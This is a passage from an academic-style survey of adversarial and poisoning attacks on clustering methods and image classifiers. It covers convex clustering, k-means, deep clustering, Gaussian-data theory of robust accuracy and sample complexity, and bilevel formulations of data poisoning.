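| Dataset | Points | Budget | Best shift on the grid | Pairs affected | Shift from fmincon | Pairs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 7 | −6.45 | 50% | −7.97 | 45% |
| Seeds | 140 | 2 | 0.95 | 30% | 1.985 | 24% |
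| Wine | 178 | 0.2 | −0.154 | 24% | 0.0387 | 23% |

The optimiser did worse every time, and its solution for Iris exceeds the stated budget. The damage changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based optimiser no direction to move in. With a convex model, the effect of each perturbation is easy to compute, but finding the worst perturbation can still be hard.

The Seeds results also show that a count of changed labels depends on how the program numbers the clusters. The grid's attack changed 25 labels and the optimiser's changed 75, but the grid's attack affected more pairs.

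If the Iris data are in millimetres, the safe shifts extend to about 5% of the feature's range in one direction and 18% in the other. The fourth Iris feature is petal width, which runs from 0.1 to 2.5 cm in the usual file, so a shift of 4.30 cm would be nearly twice the whole range. Zheng and Li state that no perturbation exceeds roughly 30% of the feature's range, so their budget of 7 implies a range of at least 23, which fits the 24 mm span of petal widths. The Seeds feature, the area of a wheat kernel, runs from about 10.6 to 21.2, so the best shift is 9% of the range. The Wine feature is the amount of proline, which runs from 278 to 1,680, so Zheng and Li must have rescaled it. If it now runs from 0 to 1, the two Wine shifts are 15% and 4% of the range.

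The recovery condition probably does not cover the Iris experiment either. Zheng and Li set γ to 500. If all weights were equal to one, γ would have to be below 24/100 = 0.24 even in millimetres, and a value of 500 would merge all the flowers, so the weights must have been different. Sun and colleagues describe a typical choice, which gives a positive weight only to pairs of near neighbours. Most pairs within a large cluster then have weight zero, but the condition requires a positive weight for every pair within a cluster. These weights also depend on the data, so moving a flower changes which pairs have a positive weight. The theory does not predict the measured thresholds of −1.15 and 4.30.

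### From one dimension to many

An attacker can only move a point on a line left or right. The attacks on linear classifiers worked by adding up many small changes across thousands of inputs, which is impossible with a single feature. It is therefore unclear whether thresholds found on a line are relevant to small perturbations of images.

The recovery condition holds in any dimension because it is stated in terms of distances. In 784 dimensions, changing each coordinate by only 0.036 moves a point a distance of 1. But whether that is a small perturbation depends on how far apart the clusters are. For two clusters of equal size and equal weights, the condition's two inequalities can both hold only if the distance between the averages is more than twice the largest distance within a cluster.

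Suppose each of d coordinates varies independently around its cluster's average with standard deviation σ. Two points in the same cluster are then typically σ√(2d) apart, so the cluster averages must be at least 2σ√(2d) apart. If that distance is spread evenly over the coordinates, the averages differ by about 2.8σ in each. A classifier using only one coordinate would then be right about 92% of the time.

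Tiny coordinated changes are dangerous in the opposite case, when each input carries very little information and a classifier is accurate only because it combines thousands of them. The condition excludes such data, so convex clustering is provably stable only on data that are easy to separate, where a small perturbation should have little effect unless γ is close to one of its limits. Raw images are rarely that easy to separate. To get three clean clusters of handwritten digits for their experiments, Biggio and colleagues kept only the 700 images of each digit closest to its average.

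### Bridges and averages

Biggio and colleagues attacked single-linkage clustering, which security researchers often use to group malicious software. The algorithm starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives the final clusters. For example, if the points are at 0, 1, 2 and 6, 7, 8 and the cut is at height 3, the gap of 4 keeps the two groups apart. Adding one point at 4 replaces that gap with two gaps of 2, so all seven points become one cluster. Biggio and colleagues call such a point a bridge.

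They let the algorithm choose the cut that came closest to the original clusters, so they measured the least damage the attack could do. On 475 samples of malicious software, 25 bridges raised the number of clusters from about 9 to 20–25. On 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, adding images of random pixels had no effect, because each one formed its own cluster. But about two well-placed images, 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters from 3 to the maximum allowed, 100. Almost every final cluster still contained images of only one digit. A likely reason is that the bridges joined different digits high in the tree, so the algorithm had to cut lower to keep them apart, which split each digit into many clusters.

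Biggio and colleagues concluded that high dimension protects clustering from random points but makes it much more vulnerable to crafted ones. The protection from random points follows from the same cancellation that makes random noise weak against linear classifiers. But the evidence for greater vulnerability to crafted points is a comparison between datasets that differ in many ways besides dimension. The bridges were also new images rather than small changes to existing ones, and the first ones looked like the digits they were meant to connect.

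In another test, Biggio and colleagues changed 100 images of a 3 so that they would join the cluster of 6s. This worked when each image could move by an L2 distance of 3 to 4, and many of the altered images still looked like a 3. An average digit image has a norm of about 9, so these changes were at least a third of that. The attack worked less well with a larger limit, because some of the altered images had served as bridges for the rest, and moving them farther broke the connection.

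They suggested that methods based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better, because a single point has little influence on an average. Convex clustering with equal weights is a counterexample. Its clusters also depend on averages, but each added point pulls every centre with strength γ. Two clusters merge once their averages are no more than nγ apart. Adding a fifth point at 14 to the data 0, 2, 10 and 14, with γ still at 2.5, raises this threshold to 12.5. The averages are now 1 and 12.67, so all five points form one cluster. The attacker can therefore merge the clusters by copying an existing point, without building a bridge between them.

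*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) studies what happens to k-means when an attacker moves one point. K-means groups points to minimise the total squared distance from each point to the average of its cluster. When a point leaves a cluster, the cluster's average shifts away from that point, and another point near the boundary may then change cluster too. For example, the best two clusters for the points 0, 0, 8, 8, 15, 15, 15 and 15 are {0, 0, 8, 8} and the four 15s, with a total squared distance of 64. Putting both 8s with the 15s would give 65.3. If the attacker moves one of the 8s to 15, leaving the other 8 with the 0s gives a total of 42.7, while putting it with the 15s gives 40.8. The untouched 8 therefore changes cluster, and the moved point is not an outlier, because four others share its value.

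Chhabra and colleagues proved that this can happen in k-means under certain conditions. Their proof moves the point to the other cluster's average, so it does not cover small perturbations. In their experiments, they searched for the most effective shift within limits that kept the point from looking unusual. On 140 wheat kernels, two points changed cluster under k-means, including the one that moved. On 400 recorded hand postures, five did. The attack did more damage to Ward's method, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose merger least increases the squared distances. One altered image moved 24 of 363 small digit images to the wrong cluster, although on larger digit images the figures were 11 and 2 out of 400. These results fit the conjecture about averages, but the experiments did not test k-means and Ward's method on the same dataset.

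Later attacks need less knowledge of the target. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, used a genetic algorithm to improve the noise without any information about the clustering method. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that when 25 images were altered to fool each of four clustering methods, all 100 also changed cluster under the other three. This may be because the images had moved so far into another cluster that most methods would agree about them.

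### Attacks on deep clustering

A deep clustering model is a neural network trained without labels to output, for each image, the probability that it belongs to each of k clusters. *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, 2022) argues that the earlier attacks do not suit these models. Traditional clustering runs again whenever the data change, so an attacker can poison it. A deep clustering model is normally trained once and then left fixed, so the natural attack is to alter the images it receives after training. The earlier attacks also rely on searches that would take too much computation on large images.

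The attack used a second network, a generator, to produce a perturbation for each image. The generator was trained to move the model's cluster probabilities as far as possible from their original values while keeping the perturbation's L2 norm under a limit. It had access to the model's outputs but not its weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar set of larger photographs. Accuracy is the share of images in the right group after matching clusters to true classes.

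| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | STL-10, before | STL-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79% | 10% | 85% | 12% |
| MiCE | 83% | 44% | 62% | 43% |
| NNM | 84% | 41% | 81% | 25% |
| SCAN | 82% | 48% | 79% | 22% |
| SPICE | 92% | 36% | 94% | 16% |
| RUC | 90% | 33% | 87% | 30% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so a model would score 10% if it put every image in one cluster. The models came close to doing this, putting most of the altered images into a few clusters. SPICE put most of the altered STL-10 images into its "cat" cluster. Linear classifiers collapse in a similar way under a large universal perturbation, although here each image had its own perturbation.

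Attacks computed on one model often worked on others, but not always. On CIFAR-10, Chhabra and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the true classes using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Images altered to fool SPICE lowered SCAN's NMI from 0.72 to 0.33 but left CC's at 0.71. Images altered to fool CC had almost no effect on SPICE. They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. Face++ returns only the final groups, so they computed the perturbations on a CC model trained on the same faces. The service's NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62.

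Neither defence tested was adequate. RUC, which includes a form of adversarial training, took larger perturbations to fool than the other models, but its accuracy still fell by more than half. A detector of unusual images caught between 12% and 19% of the altered ones, depending on the dataset. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) reports that defences adapted from classification also do not work well for networks that place similar images close together so that a clustering method can group them. An ensemble of deliberately varied networks did better.

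Adversarial training looks more successful on k-means. Omari, Kim and Montague (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*, grouped handwritten digits into 856 clusters and labelled each cluster by majority vote. Accuracy was about 92% on clean images and 43% on images altered to fool ResNet-18, a deep network trained on the same digits. They then retrained k-means in 40 steps, starting each step from the previous cluster centres. Half the training images were perturbed, and the perturbations grew gradually stronger. Accuracy rose to 80% under attack and fell only to 90% on clean images.

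This is a much easier test than the one RUC failed. The attack on RUC was made for RUC, but the attack on k-means was always computed on the same ResNet-18, so it did not adapt to the retraining. Its budget was also 1 in the max norm, which allows any change to the image if pixels run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large can damage an image for any classifier, and the study did not compare it with random noise of the same size. The same ResNet-18, trained only on digits, also produced perturbations that cut the accuracy of k-means on pictures of clothing from 79% to 38%, which suggests that much of the damage is not specific to what the network had learned.

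### Softmax and nearest centres

Most deep classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns class scores into probabilities. In *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) proved that such a network assigns every input to the nearest of a set of centres, one for each class, which seems to connect ordinary classifiers directly to k-means.

Let f(x) be the features that enter the last layer and Wₖ the weights of class k. The network picks the class with the largest score f(x)·Wₖ. Adding the same vector v to every Wₖ raises all the scores by f(x)·v, so the winner stays the same. If there are enough features, one can generally choose v so that all the vectors Zₖ = Wₖ + v have the same length. Then

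‖f(x) − Zₖ‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2f(x)·Zₖ + ‖Zₖ‖²

and only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the largest score is the one with the nearest centre.

For example, let W₁ = (2, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1). Adding v = (−0.6, 0.3) gives the centres (1.4, 0.3) and (−0.6, 1.3), which have equal length. An input with features (1, 1) scores 2 for the first class and 1 for the second. Its squared distances to the centres are 0.65 and 2.65, so both rules pick the first class.

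The title claims more than the proof shows. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, then sets each centre to the average of its points. An attacker exploits the averaging step by moving one point to make another switch clusters. In a trained classifier, the centres come from weights fitted to labels and need not be averages. The proof therefore shows only the obvious fact that the last layer of such a network is a linear classifier applied to learned features.

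The geometry is still useful for comparing the two kinds of model. Suppose f stretches distances by at most a factor L, the nearest other centre is a distance D from the centre of the predicted class, and the features of x lie a distance r from their own centre. To change the class, an attacker must move the features at least D/2 − r, so the perturbation of the input must have a length of at least

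(D/2 − r) / L

With D = 10, r = 2 and L = 100, this bound is 0.03. Hess and colleagues prove a similar bound that also depends on where the perturbed input lands. In convex clustering, the corresponding stretch factor is at most 1 because the centres never move farther than the data. A deep network has no such limit, so widely separated groups of features may be only a tiny perturbation apart in the input.

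Hess and colleagues tried reducing r, as the bound suggests, by training networks further so that each image's features moved closer to its class average. On CIFAR-10, the number of images that an attacker could get misclassified by changing one pixel fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8. One-pixel attacks rely on a search that can miss solutions, so the test is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that follow the gradient. Pulling features together can also increase L, which would cancel some of the benefit.

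### The experiment that is missing

The vulnerability of simple clustering carries over to deep clustering, and so, loosely, does the tendency of attacked images to end up in a few groups. No one has tested the exact thresholds on a deep model. They concern changes to the training data, whereas Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra attacked models that were already trained.

A direct test would move a few training images, retrain the deep clustering model and count the pairs that changed. A deep model can give different clusters after two training runs on identical data, so the test would also need to measure that variation and count only damage beyond it as an effect of the attack.

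*VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers an easier intermediate case, running 17 clustering methods on image features from pre-trained networks that match images with text. On these features, even plain k-means put 96.1% of STL-10 images in the right group, and the best method reached 97.7%. Methods that also used text were often more accurate, but not consistently less sensitive to adversarial perturbations. One explanation is that all the methods depend on the same features, so a perturbation that changes the features affects every method.

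The network that produces these features stays fixed, so one could run convex clustering on its output and calculate how far each image's features can move before the clusters change. Attacking the images would then show how small a change in pixels is enough to move the features that far. This would separate the vulnerability that comes from the clustering, which the simple model explains, from the vulnerability that comes from the network.

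## Gaussian data: how much data robustness needs and what accuracy it costs

The recovery condition for convex clustering excludes data in which each coordinate gives only a weak clue to the class. The standard simple model of such data draws each class from a Gaussian distribution. Researchers have used this model to predict that a robust deep network needs many more training examples than an ordinary one and is less accurate on clean inputs.

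### An exact formula for robust accuracy

To generate an example, pick a label y, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then an input x whose coordinates vary independently around yμ with standard deviation σ. The two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x. Its score for the correct class, y(w·x), averages w·μ and has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. Under a max-norm budget of ε, the best attack lowers that score by ε‖w‖₁ on every input, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm. The robust accuracy is therefore

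Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

Suppose there are 100 coordinates, each with mean 0.3 towards the correct class and standard deviation 1, and every weight is 1. Then w·μ is 30, ‖w‖₁ is 100 and ‖w‖₂ is 10. Clean accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.9%. An attack budget of 0.1 lowers accuracy to Φ(2), or 97.7%, a budget of 0.3 lowers it to 50%, and a budget of 0.6 lowers it to 0.1%.

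### Why robust learning needs more examples

The formula assumes the weights are known, but a learner has to estimate them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples this takes. In their model, the class centre has length √d in d dimensions, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise σ is a small constant times d^¼. The simplest learner uses the average of yᵢxᵢ over n training examples as its weights. Each weight then equals the true coordinate plus an error of about σ/√n.

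These errors barely reduce clean accuracy, because they mostly cancel when the classifier adds up its terms. They reduce robust accuracy much more, because the attacker gains from the absolute value of every weight. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 6, training on a single example gives a clean accuracy of about 99.7%, even though the error in each weight is about six times the true value. At an attack budget of 0.25, the same classifier's robust accuracy is about 28%, and training on five examples raises it to 99%. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 60, one example is still enough for 99.7% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes about 170 examples.

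The average size of a weight error is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attacker can remove about 0.8εσ/√n per coordinate from an average score of 1 per coordinate. The classifier withstands the attack only if n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ², which grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy when ε is between ¼d^(−¼) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

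They also proved that no other learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times

ε²√d / log d

then the expected robust accuracy of any learner is barely above one half, however much computation it uses. The proof gives the attacker the learner's best estimate of the class centre, z. Given the training data, a new input from the class +1 is spread around z and one from the class −1 around −z. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the first input and add it to the second. Both are then spread around zero in the same way, so no classifier can tell them apart. With few noisy examples the estimate stays close to zero, which makes this attack affordable. The perturbation depends only on the class and the training data, so it works on many inputs and against every learner, which makes the Gaussian model a simple example of both universal perturbations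 and transferability.

### More images, real and generated

Schmidt and colleagues found the predicted pattern in deep networks. An adversarially trained network fitted nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 47% under attack and 87% without it. When they trained networks on random subsets of three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. These experiments support the prediction that robustness needs more data, but they did not test whether the number of images needed grows with √d.

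The extra examples do not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. Only the first requires labels, so they used unlabelled images to reduce the second and improved robust accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

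Artificial images have helped even more. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, mixing in images from a generative model in different proportions. The attack was 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
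| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

This result does not fit the theorem, although it seems to confirm that robust learning needs more data. The generative model had learned from CIFAR-10's training images, and the lower bound covers every way of using those images, including training a generator on them first. If the bound had been limiting robust accuracy, generated images could not have helped. The original images must have contained more information about robust classification than adversarial training had extracted.

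*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) suggests why. If the data fill only a thin surface in a high-dimensional space, a robust classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of that surface. Adversarial training checks only the balls of radius ε around the training points, which can leave most of that region uncovered. For example, suppose the data lie along a line and the training points are 2ε apart, so that neighbouring balls just touch. In two dimensions, the balls cover 79% of the region within ε of the line. In 100 dimensions they cover about 12%, and in 3,072 dimensions about 2%. The paper proves that adversarial training can therefore need far more data than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which also labels the gaps correctly. Generated images may help by filling some of these gaps.

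The Gaussian model also predicts that more data can do harm. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* and related work reviewed by Hayes (2020) in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* show that the effect depends on the perturbation budget. As the training set grows, the clean error of an adversarially trained linear classifier can fall steadily, fall after a temporary rise, or fall and then keep rising. Wu and colleagues' results show no such harm from generated images, except for a 0.2-point drop in robust accuracy when they left out all the real images.

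### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness improves with size. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

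Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate extrapolates very far from the data, since the best network used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

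Attacks with a budget of 8/255 evidently change what some of these small images show, which plausibly explains the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the others right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Using these labels and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class clearly. Leaving those out raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three labellers are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely.

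The record has barely moved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached that figure by suppressing variations of internal features around their averages in the leaderboard's then top network, which had 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer comes close to the record, with 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy.

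*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a network that behaves partly at random and had no adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, so the figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The second prediction comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In its example, the first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The other d features are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean in the direction of the label. If there are 10,000 of these features, each with a mean of 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

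An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The same classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

Every classifier faces this choice. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Without an attack, the label is usually −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of inputs. Under attack, the label is usually +1 and the attacker has reversed the weak features, which is possible for 95% of inputs. The classifier sees the same kind of input in both cases, so it has to treat them the same way. If it follows the weak features in a fraction q of such conflicts, its clean accuracy is 95% + 5%·q and its robust accuracy is at most 95%·(1 − q). Each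 point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

Adversarial training makes this choice automatically. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, with an average of at least 0.04 here, an ordinary SVM gets more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained SVM gives the weak features no weight and gets 95% on both. A feature helps robust accuracy only if its average lean towards the correct class is larger than the attack's budget. They found the same threshold in a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s. Unlike adversarial training, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely related to the label. Ordinary training on only a few of the most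 informative pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training.

Deep networks also lost clean accuracy. The table shows results for a residual network trained and attacked on CIFAR-10 with the same max-norm budget.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
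| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

On handwritten digits, a budget of 0.1 did not reduce accuracy, and a budget of 0.3 reduced it by about two percentage points. Adversarial training even improved clean accuracy on digits when there were few training images, probably because it made the network rely less on accidental patterns.

Robust networks still lose accuracy on clean images, but less than they used to. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. About half of the comparisons by design used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.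 Many robust networks also trained on extra images that the ordinary ones did not have, so the gap may understate the accuracy lost to robustness.

### Is the cost intrinsic?

A drop in clean accuracy does not prove that the data force a trade-off. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues replied to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated. If any two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, an image perturbed by at most ε per pixel stays closer to its original than to any image of another class, measured by the largest pixel difference. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest image is then right on every image, clean or perturbed. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods.

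However, separation in a finite dataset does not show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs. No classifier can be both in the example with 10,000 weak features, yet a sample from it is well separated. If we draw 10,000 inputs, even the closest two will typically differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, which is far more than twice the budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the images they measured.

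*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, that the attack in the example does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the attacker reverses 10,000 weak features, the input looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong, so the other class is the better answer judged by the clean data. A defender of the example can reply that people may see only the strong feature and would then still call the classifier's new answer a mistake. Whether the example applies to images therefore depends on whether the weak features are part of what makes an image a cat or only correlate with cats.

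The effect of extra data is better evidence against a fixed trade-off. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the loss of accuracy comes from the data distribution, so more training data would not reduce it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, using 90% generated images raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each. Their transformer and Bartoldson and colleagues' network both have higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network that Tsipras and colleagues tested in 2018, although they are much larger. Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable. The remaining gap of several points could be intrinsic or due to training methods that still use data inefficiently.

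### An attacker who can mislabel everything

Hayes found a case in which adversarial training on Gaussian data behaves quite differently from adversarial training on images. The input is a single number, with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier predicts the sign of θx, so its answers depend only on the sign of θ. Its accuracy is 84.13%, the best possible, when θ is positive and 15.87% when θ is negative.

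Hayes trained θ on attacked inputs with a budget of 20. This budget lets the attacker move a typical input from 1 to −19, far beyond the other class, so in effect every training example can have the wrong label. Test accuracy was still 84.06%, compared with 84.12% after training without an attack. Any two positive values of θ give the same classifier, so the difference is no more than sampling error on 100,000 test inputs.

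The explanation lies in how gradient descent moves θ. Hayes used the loss −yθx, which the best attack raises to

−yθx + ε|θ|

With a learning rate λ, each training step changes θ to

θ + λ(yx − ε·sign(θ))

The average of yx is 1, so when θ is positive, an average step changes θ by λ(1 − ε), which is downward if ε is larger than 1. When θ is negative, the average step is λ(1 + ε), which is upward and longer. θ keeps crossing zero, but it spends more time above zero because it takes more steps to come down than to go up.

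Take ε = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, so that downward steps are 0.25 and upward steps are 1.25. Starting just above zero, θ goes to about −0.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and back to its starting value. It is positive at five of the six points in the cycle. In general, the upward and downward movements must balance over a long run, so the share of steps at which θ is positive is

½(1 + 1/ε)

This is 83% for ε = 1.5 but 52.5% for ε = 20. The accuracy of 84.06% therefore depends on when training stopped. If training with ε = 20 stopped at a random step, the classifier would have about 84% accuracy slightly more than half the time and about 16% otherwise, for an average of about 52%. Hayes also notes that the chance of ending with a good classifier falls towards one half as the budget grows.

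The classifier does not solve the training problem either. With ε = 20, the average worst-case loss is −θ + 20|θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0, where the classifier cannot distinguish the classes. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate keeps overshooting that point.

The effect also appeared with 100 coordinates. With budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times the class average, accuracy reached 100% after about ten passes through the data. With a budget of ten times the average, accuracy was between 80% and 90% for two of the three losses Hayes tried. For the third, the hinge loss that SVMs use, it swung between 0% and 100% during training.

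A deep network behaved differently. When Hayes adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its accuracy never rose above 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. A likely reason is that the attack on the linear model adds only a constant to each training step and leaves the informative term yx unchanged. In contrast, a budget of 127/255 can turn every image almost uniformly grey, which leaves the network little to learn from.

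Hayes concludes that results on simple Gaussian data may not hold for real datasets. The counterexample shows this for clean accuracy after training with enormous budgets. It does not contradict the results of Schmidt and colleagues or Tsipras and colleagues, which concern robust accuracy under budgets that are small compared with the range of the features. In Hayes's example, no positive θ gives useful robust accuracy at ε = 20, because the attacker can change nearly every answer.

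### When only the linear classifier fails

Studying only simple classifiers can also make robustness look impossible when a more complex classifier could achieve it. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (2019), which Hayes also discusses, describes data for which a robust classifier exists but no linear classifier is robust.

Schmidt and colleagues analysed a similar case in which each coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, and each matches the label with a probability of 52%. A linear classifier that adds them up produces a total that averages 400 towards the correct class, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.08 per coordinate can shift the total by 800, which makes the classifier wrong nearly every time. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear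 classifier can have a small robust error at this budget. One that reads a single coordinate, for example, resists the attack but is right only 52% of the time.

A classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by first rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is closer. With this nonlinear step, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning.

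Schmidt and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. They replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds, and the network needed far fewer images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was close to the best then known. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as expected for photographs with many intermediate shades. Amini and colleagues' method, which suppresses small variations in the network's features rather than in the pixels, did help on CIFAR-10.

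Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) note in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that every linear classifier has a robust error of one half on Gaussian data, no better than guessing, if the attacker may change a few coordinates by any amount. This is because one extreme value can outweigh all the other coordinates. Their classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest, where k is the number of coordinates the attacker may change. Suppose the products are 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the attacker changes the 2 to −100. The ordinary sum falls from 4 to −98. After discarding one product at each end, the sum is 1, which is still positive, so the predicted class doesn't change.

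When the coordinates vary independently, a version that first drops unreliable coordinates has the lowest possible robust error as the dimension grows. In some of these cases, it cancels the attack as long as k stays below a certain power of the dimension. Delgosha and colleagues also cite a proof that ReLU networks fail under this attack, as linear classifiers do. But that failure depends on changes of unlimited size, and the pixels of an ordinary image have a fixed range.

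## Poisoned training data in convex models and neural networks

The attacks on Gaussian data changed the inputs to a classifier whose weights were already fixed. An attacker who poisons the training data has to predict how training will respond, which makes poisoning a bilevel problem:

maximise V(θ) over the poison, subject to: θ minimises the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together

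Here θ stands for the model's weights, and V is the trained model's loss on the inputs the attacker wants it to get wrong. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) connects this to a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first as the leader and the training algorithm responds as the follower.

### Replacing training with an equation

If the training loss is smooth and convex, its gradient is zero at a minimum and nowhere else. The attacker can therefore replace the condition "θ minimises the training loss" with the equation "the gradient at θ is zero". This substitution fails for a deep network, whose training loss can have many minima.

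Suppose someone fits a line y = βx through the origin by least squares to ten points at (1, 1), and an attacker adds one more point at (x, −3). The attacker can choose x. Setting the gradient to zero gives

10(1 − β) + x(−3 − βx) = 0, so β = (10 − 3x) / (10 + x²)

The training problem has disappeared, and the slope is now an explicit function of the attacker's choice.

The attacker still has to find the best x, and that problem is not convex. If V is the squared error at a clean point, (1 − β)², then V is zero at x = 0, rises to 1.41 near x = 7.9, and falls back towards 1 because a very distant point at height −3 flattens the line. V also has a small peak of 0.04 near x = −1.3, where an attacker who starts at x = −1 and always moves uphill gets stuck.

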